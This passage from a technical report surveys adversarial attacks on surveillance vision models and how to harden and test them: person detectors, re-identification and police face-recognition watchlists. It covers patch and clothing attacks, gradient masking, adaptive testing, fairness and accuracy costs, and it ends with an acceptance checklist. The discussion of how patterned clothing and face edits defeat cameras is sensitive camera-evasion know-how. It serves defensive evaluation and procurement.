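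PBCAT could well have the same problem. It places its patches only inside labelled boxes, and its main tests always put the adversarial pattern on a person, so a detector that had learned to treat the pattern as a sign of a person would score well on them. The patches go on 80 kinds of object, and half the boxes have none, which may weaken the link between pattern and person. The only way to tell is to show the detector patterned cloth that no one is wearing, which would take little effort.

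Detectors can also learn shortcuts unrelated to clothing. One phase of *ARMOR* (2026), a training method for detectors that work on aerial images, puts random patches on objects and blacks out the background. A detector can do well in that phase by reporting anything that isn't black, so the method ends with a hybrid training phase meant to undo such shortcuts.

### Training on distances

A person detector has a fixed set of answers, as did the face model that had to choose among ten people, but a watchlist can change. A police force may add a face in the morning and expect the system to find that person in the afternoon without retraining. Re-identification must also work on new people, since the people in future footage were not in the training data.

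These systems therefore compare templates, which researchers usually call embeddings. Training should place two pictures of one person close together and pictures of different people far apart. A common way to do this is the triplet loss:

loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here a is a picture, p another picture of the same person, n a picture of someone else, d the distance between two embeddings and m a margin. Suppose m is 0.3, the distance from a to p is 0.6 and the distance from a to n is 1.0. The loss is zero because n is further from a than p is by more than the margin. If an attack on a changes these distances to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss rises to 0.4 and the stranger becomes the closer match. Adversarial training looks for such changes and adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

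Many networks are also trained with an ordinary classifier on top that identifies the people in the training set. Engineers later discard the classifier and keep the part that produces embeddings. In *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suspected that discarding the classifier also loses some of the robustness. They took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, froze everything except the classifier, and retrained the classifier on clean images. Robust accuracy fell from 54.0% to 50.8%, and in a larger network from 53.1% to 50.2%.

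A loss of three points suggests that most of the robustness is in the part that engineers keep. But the experiment used ten classes of object and no pictures of people. Zhou and colleagues' re-identification tests on Market-1501, a standard collection of pedestrian images, offer a more direct comparison. Under attack, the model's top result was the right person in 47.9% of searches after training against attacks on the classifier, and in 52.3% after training against attacks on the distances. Distance-based training was also better on clean images, at 88.0% compared with 85.5%.

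### Re-identification

Zhou and colleagues then refined their method by generating synthetic pictures of people who had few images or who appeared mostly on one camera. They also trained a second network to distinguish the embeddings of attacked pictures from those of clean ones, and trained the main network to make the two indistinguishable. Finally, they split each batch in two and favoured updates that improved results on both parts, to prepare the model for new people and new attacks.

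The table gives the share of searches in which ResNet-50, a common network, ranks the right person first. The attack changes every pixel of the search image by up to 8 to move the image's embedding towards that of a very different person.

| Collection | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Hardened, clean | Hardened, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 92.0% | 0.2% | 88.2% | 55.2% |
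| DukeMTMC | 83.8% | 0.0% | 75.8% | 43.5% |
| MSMT17 | 76.6% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 26.7% |
| CUHK03 | 44.4% | 0.0% | 21.6% | 4.0% |

The gain over an undefended model is very large on the first two collections. An earlier defence, DAS, reached only 24.9% on Market-1501 under the same attack. Most of the improvement over DAS came from Zhou and colleagues' own version of plain distance-based training, which reached 52.3% by itself, and the refinements added about three points. The figures are the best of three runs, so they are slightly higher than a typical run would give.

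Hardening reduced accuracy on clean images by four percentage points on Market-1501 and by 27 on MSMT17, a larger collection. A supplier would struggle to sell a system that finds the right person in ordinary footage half the time when the unprotected version does so three times in four.

Moving a model to a new site was even harder. A model hardened on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC found the right person in 34.7% of clean searches and 12.9% of attacked ones. The ordinary model managed only 27.7% on clean images from the new site, so much of the problem is the difficulty of re-identification itself. Even so, a robustness figure from the supplier's own footage is weak evidence of how a model will perform on a customer's cameras.

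Results also varied between people. On Market-1501, the hardened model's average precision per person had a mean of about 68% and a standard deviation of 23 points, even after the synthetic pictures had reduced the spread.

Training with Zhou and colleagues' method took 545 seconds per round, compared with 329 for plain distance-based training and 21 for ordinary training. Over 120 rounds on one processor, that is about 18 hours, compared with 41 minutes for ordinary training. The method takes two thirds longer than plain distance-based training, which is a lot of extra time for a gain of three points, although Zhou and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

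A bigger weakness is the threat model, since all these tests faintly altered every pixel of a digital image. The images given to a re-identification model show mostly clothing, so the most important attack in front of a camera is a changed pattern on a jacket, which these tests did not cover.

### Face recognition

A semantic attack makes a face look slightly older, turns the head or alters the lighting, rather than adding faint noise or a patch. A human would still recognise the person. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested seven face recognition models against such edits. Each model matched at least 99% of clean pairs of photographs in the LFW collection, but between 40% and 53% under strong edits.

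StyleAT defends face recognition models against attacks that edit the face. It fine-tunes an existing model with three triplet losses: one on clean faces, one on edited faces, and one on edited faces with faint noise added. The third is needed because some editing attacks also leave invisible noise, and a model might otherwise learn to resist only the edits. For each attacked face, StyleAT uses the most similar face of another person in the batch as the comparison, because the model is most likely to confuse those two.

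Finding a damaging edit is slow, so training uses only three search steps, while the tests use 30. The table gives the share of genuine pairs that one of the two hardened models, a ResNet, still matched after an attack edited one picture in the pair. "Familiar" edits come from BoundStyle, the attack used in training, and "unfamiliar" edits come from another attack, DiffPrivate. Both attacks are below their maximum strength.

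| Training | Clean, LFW | Familiar, LFW | Familiar, VGG-Face | Unfamiliar, LFW | Unfamiliar, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 70.8% | 59.6% | 71.8% | 30.3% |
| Covered faces | 99.1% | 69.4% | 55.8% | 85.6% | 38.1% |
| StyleAT | 99.5% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 86.6% | 41.9% |

StyleAT improved every result under attack without any loss on clean photographs. Training on covered faces, the 2020 method, helped against the unfamiliar edits but did slightly worse than no defence against the familiar ones. A supplier that has trained its model to withstand stickers and glasses therefore can't assume that it will withstand other attacks. Kilany and Mahfouz also note that adversarially trained face systems in general remain vulnerable to attacks that work by a different mechanism.

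The gains from hardening shrank at the maximum strength. On VGG-Face, the hardened ResNet matched 35.3% of pairs under the familiar attack, compared with 34.6% without hardening. People also found these pictures much harder to match, so the edit may have changed the apparent identity in some of the failures.

An attacker who designs edits against the original model, unaware of the hardening, is much less successful. A second hardened model, RepVGG, still matched 88.9% of LFW pairs under the strongest unfamiliar edits, compared with 38.0% for the unprotected version and 69.9% with the best simple image filter. Against the familiar edits, filters added at most six points. DiffPure, which tries to clean an image with a generative model before recognition, added up to 36.6 points against the unfamiliar attack but lowered the match rate by up to six points against the familiar one.

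The test was small, with 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face. The rise from 70.8% to 84.3% on LFW is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 59.6% to 65.4% on VGG-Face is less certain. Each training run took four days on eight processors, after about nine processor-days of preparation.

For a watchlist, the choice of threshold matters more than the sample size. Shapira and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of pairs of different people would count as a match. In a search against 18,000 faces, that would produce about 180 false matches for every passer-by. With a list of that length, the imaginary police force gets one false alert per 5,700 people, or roughly one per 100 million comparisons. At such a strict threshold, a smaller drop in similarity would cause a genuine match to be missed, so both models would probably miss more attacked faces. It is unknown whether the hardened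 model would still do better.

The edits were also digital. Shapira and colleagues considered someone who submits an altered picture electronically, for example to open an account, and left out anything worn in front of a camera. They also focused on avoiding a match rather than on impersonation, which could send officers after the wrong person when a watchlist is used.

There is therefore little evidence that hardening protects face recognition on a street. Wu and colleagues tested simulated glasses on ten known people, and Shapira and colleagues tested edited photographs at a threshold no police force could use. A supplier that claims more for a live system should be able to show results from its own trial, with volunteers wearing the accessories, a watchlist of realistic length and the threshold the customer will use.

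## Testing a hardened model and putting it into service

A supplier usually reports how a hardened model performs against the attack used in training, which is the attack it is most likely to withstand. A buyer needs five tests: clean footage from the site's own cameras, the training attack, attacks that the supplier left out of training, an attack designed for this model, and a supervised physical trial. Their cost rises roughly in that order, so the buyer can send a model that fails an early test back to the supplier before paying for the physical trial.

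### From clean footage to unfamiliar attacks

The first test needs footage from the cameras the system will run on, because accuracy can fall sharply at a new site. Testers also run the old model on the same footage to see what hardening has changed in ordinary use.

Testers then repeat the training attack with several random starts and more search steps than the supplier used. If robust accuracy is 60% with ten steps but 45% with 100, the supplier's search was too weak to measure the model's robustness.

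Defences that perform similarly against familiar attacks can perform very differently against unfamiliar ones. Zheng and colleagues retrained several patch-finding defences on their large collection of patches, then tested them on two kinds of patch kept out of the training data. Against familiar patches, the person detector's AP50 was between 71% and 79% with both SAC and Adyolo. Against one of the unfamiliar kinds, it was still 71% with SAC but only 22% with Adyolo. Testers should therefore report the lowest result across the held-out attacks as well as the average.

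### Hidden gradients

Most attacks follow the gradient to find input changes that fool the model. A defence can look strong in testing because it makes the gradient useless to the attack, even though inputs that fool the model still exist.

The two-input person detector used earlier to explain adversarial training shows how this happens. It gives the inputs 0.5 and 0.2 a score of 0.3, and an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.15 can lower that to −0.15. Suppose the supplier rounds each input to the nearest 0.05 before scoring it. A tiny change to an input no longer affects the score, so the gradient is zero, a search that starts from the original inputs never moves, and the tester records a failed attack. But the inputs 0.35 and 0.35 still give −0.15, and an attacker can find them by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. Trying 100 random changes would almost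 certainly expose the weakness too.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Ordinary adversarial training was one of the two that held up.

Another defence converted each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to reach 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. A better attack cut that to 30%, which was lower than adversarial training achieved without the conversion. In the developers' own tests, attacks made against a different model had already lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the developers' attack with full access did, which was a sign that their full-access attack was weak.

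Athalye and colleagues list five such warning signs:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer search should do at least as well, so it is probably getting stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Knowing more should not make an attacker weaker |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient search fails | Adversarial examples exist and the search is not finding them |
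| A much larger budget does not help the attacker | The model should become easier to fool |
| An attack with no budget limit sometimes fails | The attacker could replace the whole picture |

A model that shows none of these signs may still have hidden gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against treating the list as conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. Testers should average the gradient over many runs when they evaluate those defences.

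### An attack designed for this model

By 2020, nearly all newly published defences came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all 13 that they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Some developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that did not correspond to success. An attack on a person detector, for example, might lower the average confidence of all the boxes but leave one above the threshold, so the person is still detected and the model looks robust.

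The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs its own attack. A score from a standard package is therefore only a starting point.

In their 2025 comparison, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC but had little effect on PAD. They attribute PAD's resistance partly to a complex segmentation model that makes the gradients hard to use. A buyer should therefore test further, since a stronger attack may get around this difficulty.

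Testing a detector with attacks made against other models can also make it look more robust than it is. Winter and colleagues found that recent attacks that faintly alter the image transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors. But when Zheng and colleagues tested 11 undefended detectors with patches made against each one, a transformer-based detector did worst, with an average AP50 of 4.6%.

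The team that runs the adaptive attack should be independent of the supplier and have access to the model's code, parameters and training data. It should also be free to use as much computing power as it needs, because a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

The team should count an image as correct only if the model gets it right under every attack. Suppose two attacks each leave 70 of 100 images correct. If they fool the model on entirely different images, only 40 are correct under both, and an average of 70% would overstate the model's robustness. If the supplier changes the model after seeing the results, the team has to attack the new version.

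### The physical trial

Distance, angle and light can change the result of a physical trial. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to nine metres, probably because the patch looked smaller. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. A trial held at noon with distant volunteers seen from the side would therefore overstate a model's robustness.

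Each volunteer should walk the same route in a plain shirt, a shirt with an ordinary busy pattern and a shirt with an adversarial pattern, in random order. If the detector finds the person on 95% of the plain-shirt walks, 90% of the busy-pattern walks and 60% of the adversarial walks, the busy pattern accounts for about five points of the loss and the attack for another 30. Testers should also hang the adversarial fabric in the camera's view with nobody wearing it, to check that the detector does not report a person.

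The trial needs the volunteers' consent and a supervisor who can stop it. On a working railway, staff must watch the tracks themselves throughout. Testers should lock up the garments and pattern files afterwards, because these work as attacks on a system that may soon be live.

### Counting each kind of failure

A detector can miss a person, label the person as something else, put the box in the wrong place or report someone who is not there. AP50 combines these errors into one score and can almost completely hide some of them. Suppose a picture contains four people and the detector's four most confident boxes are all correct. If an attack adds 100 false detections of people with lower confidence, AP50 stays at 100%, because precision was perfect each time the detector found a real person. If the site's confidence threshold is low enough to include the false detections, the operator gets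 100 false alerts.

AP50 can also exaggerate a problem. It counts a box shifted far enough to the side as a failure, just like a missed person, although an operator would still see someone in the picture. Whether the shift matters depends on the site. On a railway, it could make a person on the track appear to be on the platform.

Winter and colleagues measure localisation and classification separately. A buyer should ask for a count of each kind of error at the threshold the site will use. They should also ask for the processing time per frame, because some attacks create so many detection boxes that the software slows down and may skip frames. For a watchlist, testers should count attackers who avoid a match separately from those who pass as someone on the list.

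### Differences between groups

Adversarial training can make a model much less accurate on some classes than on others. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), using CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class. After ordinary training, attacks with a perturbation budget of 8 fooled the model on every image. The table gives error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

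| Class | Ordinary, clean | Hardened, clean | Hardened, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Hardening raised the error rate on clean images by 23.5 percentage points for cats and 4.3 for cars, and it also protected cats much less against attack. A simplified version of the researchers' theoretical example shows why. Suppose a detector reduces each image to one number, which averages 2 for people and −2 for background, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The best boundary is at −0.34, where the detector misses 12.1% of people and wrongly reports 4.8% of backgrounds as people. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.5 in effect moves the averages to 1.5 and −1.5, so adversarial training moves the boundary to −0.08. On clean images, the detector now misses 14.9% of people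 and wrongly reports 2.8% of backgrounds. The average error rate rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, because the additional errors on people, the harder class, are largely offset by fewer errors on backgrounds.

A person detector doesn't treat ethnic groups as separate classes, so this result may not apply to them. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) provides other evidence that robustness varies between groups of people, using models that estimate age from a face. Images labelled as showing Black people tended to be easier to attack in every model tested, while the pattern for some other groups varied between models. Some of the differences came from pretraining and persisted after further training. The models had not been hardened, so the study can't show what effect hardening would have had.

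Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested adversarial training, but on income records. Before any attack, a simple model predicted a high income for men 19.0 percentage points more often than for women. Adversarial training left that gap almost unchanged at 18.5 points. Under attack, the gap grew by 4.9 points in the ordinary model and by only 0.7 in the hardened one.

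The researchers then added a limit on the gap, which roughly halved it. Under attack, the hardened model's rate of recognising high earners had been 16 points higher for men than for women. With the limit, the rate was about three points higher for women. In a small neural network, a ten-point advantage for men became a ten-point advantage for women. A force that equalised false alerts between groups could similarly create a difference in misses, so it needs both rates for every group.

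Correcting a model for bias can also make it easier to attack, as Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. Testers therefore have to repeat the attack tests after any such correction.

None of these studies shows whether adversarial training widens the gaps between ethnic groups in a watchlist search, so the buyer has to test for this. That test should apply the same threshold to every group. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), most research instead sets a separate threshold for each group, which a street camera would not normally do.

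Testers should report results by group, distance and lighting, both with and without an attack. With four groups, three distances and three light levels, each tested both ways, there are 72 combinations, or 4,320 walks at 60 per combination. A smaller test could spread each group's walks evenly over the distances and light levels. Testers can then report in full the eight combinations of group and attack condition, and the effects of distance and light across all groups. This could miss a problem that affects one group only in the dark, so any suspicious result needs extra walks.

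### A new threshold and a new baseline

Hardening a model changes its templates, which changes its similarity scores. The results in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) suggest that the scores of adversarially trained face models are distributed very differently from those of another model. A score of 55 may therefore mean something different after the update, even if the product has the same name. The force has to make new templates from the original watchlist images, choose a new threshold and measure the source risk again. It then restarts its sequential test from the new baseline.

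Suppose the imaginary police force wants 95% confidence that the hardened system wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 people. By the rule of three, about 30,000 people who are not on the watchlist must pass without a false alert. With 20,000 people per deployment, that takes two. The test watchlist must be as long as the one in service, because no false alerts with a list a tenth as long would only support a limit of about 1 in 1,000 for the full list.

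A good system can easily fail this test. One with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 would get through 30,000 people without a false alert only 22% of the time. A test on 300,000 people would take 15 deployments but would be fairer to the supplier. The force could allow up to 20 false alerts and still have 95% confidence, and the same system would pass 92% of the time. The force must choose the size of the test in advance, or it could keep extending the test until the system passed.

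The test also needs separate footage for choosing the threshold. If staff pick the lowest setting that gives no false alerts among 30,000 people, footage of those same people can't also be used to show that the setting is safe. Volunteers on the watchlist have to walk past the cameras during the same test so staff can also measure misses.

### Running the old and new models side by side

The safest way to collect these data is to keep the old model in service and run the new one on the same footage without acting on its alerts. Staff can then compare the two models' results case by case.

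Comparing the old and new models case by case matters because a better average can hide new failures. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven hardened CIFAR-10 models. Replacing one with a more robust one still caused new failures on roughly 2% to 6% of the attacked test images. In one case, the error rate under attack fell by only 0.9 points, from 41.55% to 40.65%. The new model failed on 6.3% of the test images where the old one had succeeded, so it must have fixed old failures on about 7.2%. They also developed a training method that penalises new failures, but on average it reduced them by only 0.18 points.

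Suppose volunteers on the watchlist make 600 walks. Both models recognize them on 500 walks, only the old model on 20, only the new one on 45, and neither on 35. The new model's recognition rate is 90.8%, compared with 86.7% for the old one. If the models were equally good and the walks independent, the 65 disagreements would split at least this unevenly only about 0.3% of the time. But if 15 of the 20 walks recognized only by the old model took place after dark, compared with 2 of the 45 recognized only by the new one, the new model is worse at night. The force could then keep the old model for evening deployments until the supplier fixes the problem.

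The force must decide beforehand what to do if only the new model recognises someone wanted for a serious crime. Acting on that alert means relying on a system nobody has approved, but ignoring it may let a dangerous person walk away. One compromise is to let a named senior officer review such alerts for a short list of offences and record each decision.

### Staged release and rollback

Once the new model has passed, the force can use it at one site with extra staff, then at a third of its deployments, and then everywhere. Each stage should end after a set number of passers-by and volunteer walks, not on a set date, because a quiet month provides little evidence.

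To roll back, the force needs the old software, settings, threshold and templates. It also has to keep the old watchlist up to date. If officers add 200 faces after the switch and make templates only for the new model, the old model will not find any of those people after a rollback. Staff should rehearse the rollback and time it. Rolling back also restores the weaknesses that hardening was meant to fix, so if the force suspects an attack, it may be better to suspend the system.

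### Acceptance sheet

An outside reviewer marks each row as met, not met or not applicable, and notes where the evidence is. The force should not release the model while any row is unmet. The figures are examples, and each site should set its own before testing starts.

| Check | Evidence | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Same system | Software version, threshold, camera settings and watchlist length | All match the system tested |
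| Clean footage | Old and new models on the site's own cameras | Miss rate is below 20% and no more than two points above the old model's |
| False alerts | Checked alerts from a test whose size the force fixed in advance | None among 30,000 people, or at most 20 among 300,000 |
| Training attack | Budget, number of steps and random starts | Ten times as many steps lower the result by less than two points |
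| Held-out attacks | Separate result for each attack | The lowest result meets the site's limit |
| Hidden gradients | Results for all five warning signs | No sign is present, or the testers have explained it and attacked again |
| Adaptive attack | Independent team's log, including failed attempts | The team had full access, attacked the final version and found no result below the limit |
| Physical trial | Walks in plain, patterned and adversarial clothing, and fabric with no wearer | Results meet the limits at close range, facing the camera and in poor light |
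| Kinds of error | Counts of missed, mislabelled, misplaced and invented people, and time per frame | Each count and the time meet their own limits |
| Groups | False alerts and misses, clean and attacked, at one threshold | Every group meets the limits and has enough data to show it |
| New baseline | Separate footage for choosing the threshold and measuring the risk | Staff have reset the threshold, source risk and alarm |
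| Side-by-side run | Every case that only the new model got wrong | Staff have reviewed each case and found no unexplained pattern |
| Rollback | Timed rehearsal with the current watchlist | The old system works within 30 minutes |
| Responsibility | Names of the approving officer and the person who can suspend use | Both have signed, and neither works for the supplier |

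## What robustness costs in accuracy and computing

A hardened model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary footage than the model it replaces, and it takes more work to train and test. Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how often anyone attacks the system and how much harm a successful attack does.

### Measuring the loss against an ordinary model

Researchers who publish a hardened model normally report its clean and robust accuracy, but not what an ordinary model would score on the same clean images. In July 2026, Bunzel supplied that figure for the 186 hardened models on RobustBench. The table gives their mean loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with three ordinary models.

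| Images and attack limit | Hardened models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against the best model | Loss against the median model | Loss against the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget of 8 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the overall change | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, budget of 8 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
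| ImageNet, budget of 4 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

(CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

On ImageNet, robust models are either 8.5 or 17.9 points less accurate, depending on the comparison. The best ordinary model often has a stronger design, so hardening doesn't explain the whole gap. Buyers want to know how well the same network would have done without hardening, and the last column comes closest to showing this.

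Even that column is approximate. Bunzel matched 184 models, but for 94 of them he found no published figure for the exact network and used a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls from 17.5 points to 14.0, while the smallest loss in the column rises from 3.5 to 4.0. The ImageNet matches are all exact, but the ordinary scores come from an older training recipe, although better recipes exist. That probably makes the accuracy loss from hardening look smaller than it is.

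Percentage points can also make the loss of accuracy sound small. Accuracy for the matched CIFAR-10 models falls from about 95% to 87.5%, so errors rise from about 5 per 100 images to 12.5.

The accuracy gap between hardened and ordinary models has been narrowing. In 2019, the average hardened ImageNet model was 25 points behind the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024, the gap was 14 points.

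A railway can't assume its person detector would also lose 8.5 points, because an ImageNet model chooses one of 1,000 labels for a whole picture, while a person detector looks for one kind of object and has to locate it. The loss seems to depend on the number of possible answers, since it more than doubled on small photographs when the number of classes rose from ten to 100. Losses varied even more among the camera models described earlier, from none on clean faces with StyleAT to 27 points for re-identification on MSMT17.

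### What hardening cost one detector

In February 2026, Winter and colleagues, from the French research institute CEA List, published a closer study of detectors. They retrained YOLOv3, an older but widely used model, on images altered by different attacks. OSFD disturbs the network's internal features, so that the detector misses objects, mislabels them or reports ones that aren't there. EBAD and CAA both make the detector mislabel objects, and CAA does this by exploiting which objects usually appear together.

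The table gives the mAP, which here is the average of AP50 over all classes of object.

| Retrained on | Clean images | OSFD | Strong EBAD | Strong CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original detector) | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| Unaltered images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 |
| Weak EBAD | 75.4 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| Strong EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 |
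| 75% OSFD, 25% strong EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 |

Training on OSFD lowered the score on clean images by 2.3 points and raised the score under the same attack from 6.6 to 69.1. Training on strong EBAD, whose images were the most visibly distorted in the study, lowered the clean score by 7.1 points, about three times as much, and gave much less protection against OSFD. A supplier that chooses its training attack badly can therefore lose more accuracy on clean images and still get a weaker detector.

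Mixing the two attacks worked well. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with strong EBAD ones lowered the score on clean images by another half a point, but raised it by 11 points against strong EBAD and barely reduced it against OSFD.

Diluting the training set with clean images worked badly. When Winter and colleagues trained a detector on CAA images alone, it scored 53.0 under OSFD. When CAA images made up only a quarter of the set, that score fell to 23.0, while the score on clean images rose by about two points. Making a third of an OSFD and CAA mixture clean didn't help either, and the score on clean images fell slightly.

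The loss may be a little smaller than these figures for a camera that only has to find people. Winter and colleagues also scored the detector with all classes merged into one, so that only finding and locating objects counted. OSFD training lowered this score on clean images by 1.9 points, and strong EBAD training lowered it by 5.1.

The reported gains under attack are probably too high. Winter and colleagues prepared the training images once, before retraining, and they seem to have tested the retrained detector with attacks made against the original. An attacker who studied the retrained detector could make more effective attacks.

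The time that making the attacks takes helps to explain this shortcut. OSFD took 44 seconds per image on one graphics processor, so attacking 5,000 training images would take about 61 hours. Making new attacks in each of the 50 training rounds would take 127 days.

### Whether accuracy has to fall

Some researchers think that robustness and accuracy inherently conflict, while others attribute the loss of accuracy to a shortage of data or poor training methods. A buyer can reasonably expect a supplier to reduce this loss only if the second explanation is right.

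Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the two goals unavoidably conflict in a simple artificial task. Each input contains many weak clues and one strong clue, equal to 1 or −1, that points to the right answer 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is almost worthless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points the right way 99.9% of the time.

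An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a model that relies on it is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't turn the strong clue from 1 to −1, so a model that uses only that clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any model with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy, and any model with 96% has at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the task itself puts clean and robust accuracy in conflict. The same is true of the alternating strips that Zhang and colleagues used to motivate TRADES.

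Both groups designed their tasks to contain a conflict between accuracy and robustness, so their proofs don't show whether real photographs contain one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested for this conflict in four standard image collections. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference between corresponding pixel values. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 54 apart on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack would have to change each image by 27 to make the two identical, and the usual limit is 8.

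Yang and colleagues then proved that when classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It measures the distance from a new picture to each class and picks the nearest. They concluded that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy. Hardened models did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed that gap for two of the methods.

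This proof is a good answer to the claim that the conflict is inevitable for these benchmarks, but it does not show how to build the classifier. It assumes that the classifier knows every picture that could belong to each class. The distance test is also easy to pass, since two pictures need only one very different pixel. But pictures taken on a street may still fail it, because two distant, blurred faces can be nearly identical.

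Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, explain how a robust classifier can exist but be infeasible to learn. In their artificial task, each input contains a row of coin flips, and a fixed but arbitrary table gives the right answer for every possible row. The input also includes one small number whose sign reveals the answer. An ordinary model uses this number and is always right, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust model has to learn the table.

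With 20 coins, the table has about a million rows. A model trained on 10,000 examples has learned at most 1% of them and performs at chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy is about 50.5%. Each extra coin doubles the data needed.

Real photographs contain faint details that help an ordinary model classify them but that an attacker can easily overwrite. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 strongest patterns of variation from CIFAR-10, only about 2% of the variation between pictures remained, yet an ordinary network still classified 85% of the test images correctly. They also found that doubling the training data added about five points of certified robust accuracy, while extra computing alone helped much less.

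Unlabelled footage can supply some of the missing data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra images and a second model learns to give the same answers even under attack. But the second model also copies the first model's mistakes.

Better training methods can also reduce the loss of accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified training images whose classification an attack could change with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attacks on those images during training hardly changed the model's robustness but could improve its clean accuracy. Doing the same with the other images made the model much less robust. Ordinary adversarial training therefore seems to sacrifice some clean accuracy without a meaningful gain in robustness. *Generalist++*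 (2025) reports a method that raised a hardened ImageNet model's clean accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and its robust accuracy by 0.9 points, so the two can improve together.

Scaling up has limits, however. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many CIFAR-10 training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, close to their estimate for people. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 vision models, most of them without adversarial training, under simple attacks that needed no knowledge of the model. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point fall in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point fall. Larger models tended to have more training data, so the two figures partly reflect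 the same effect.

Even the best hardened models may be far from fully robust. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined all the images that a network confidently places in one class, such as cats. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of cats vary in about 20. More robust networks had fewer such directions, but still far more than 20 for most classes.

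Prach and Lampert's explanation fits these results best. It allows for a model that is both accurate and robust, as Yang and colleagues do, but also explains why progress towards one has been slow. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. A buyer should expect current methods to lose some accuracy, but shouldn't accept a large loss just because a supplier calls it inherent.

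### How many attacks justify the loss

Suppose hardening lowers a model's score by c points on clean inputs and raises it by g points on attacked ones. If a share q of the inputs is attacked, the average loss is (1 − q) × c and the average gain is q × g. The two are equal when

q = c / (c + g)

Below that share, the ordinary model has the better average score. Above it, the hardened one does.

An error during an attack may also matter more than an ordinary one, because someone who deliberately hides from a railway's cameras may be planning damage. If such an error matters k times as much, the break-even share becomes c / (c + k × g). The table applies both formulas to results from this and earlier sections.

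| Model and attack | c | g | Break-even share | Share if k is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector trained with PBCAT, printed patch | 0.8 | 40.3 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| YOLOv3 trained on OSFD, same attack | 2.3 | 62.5 | 3.5% | 0.4% |
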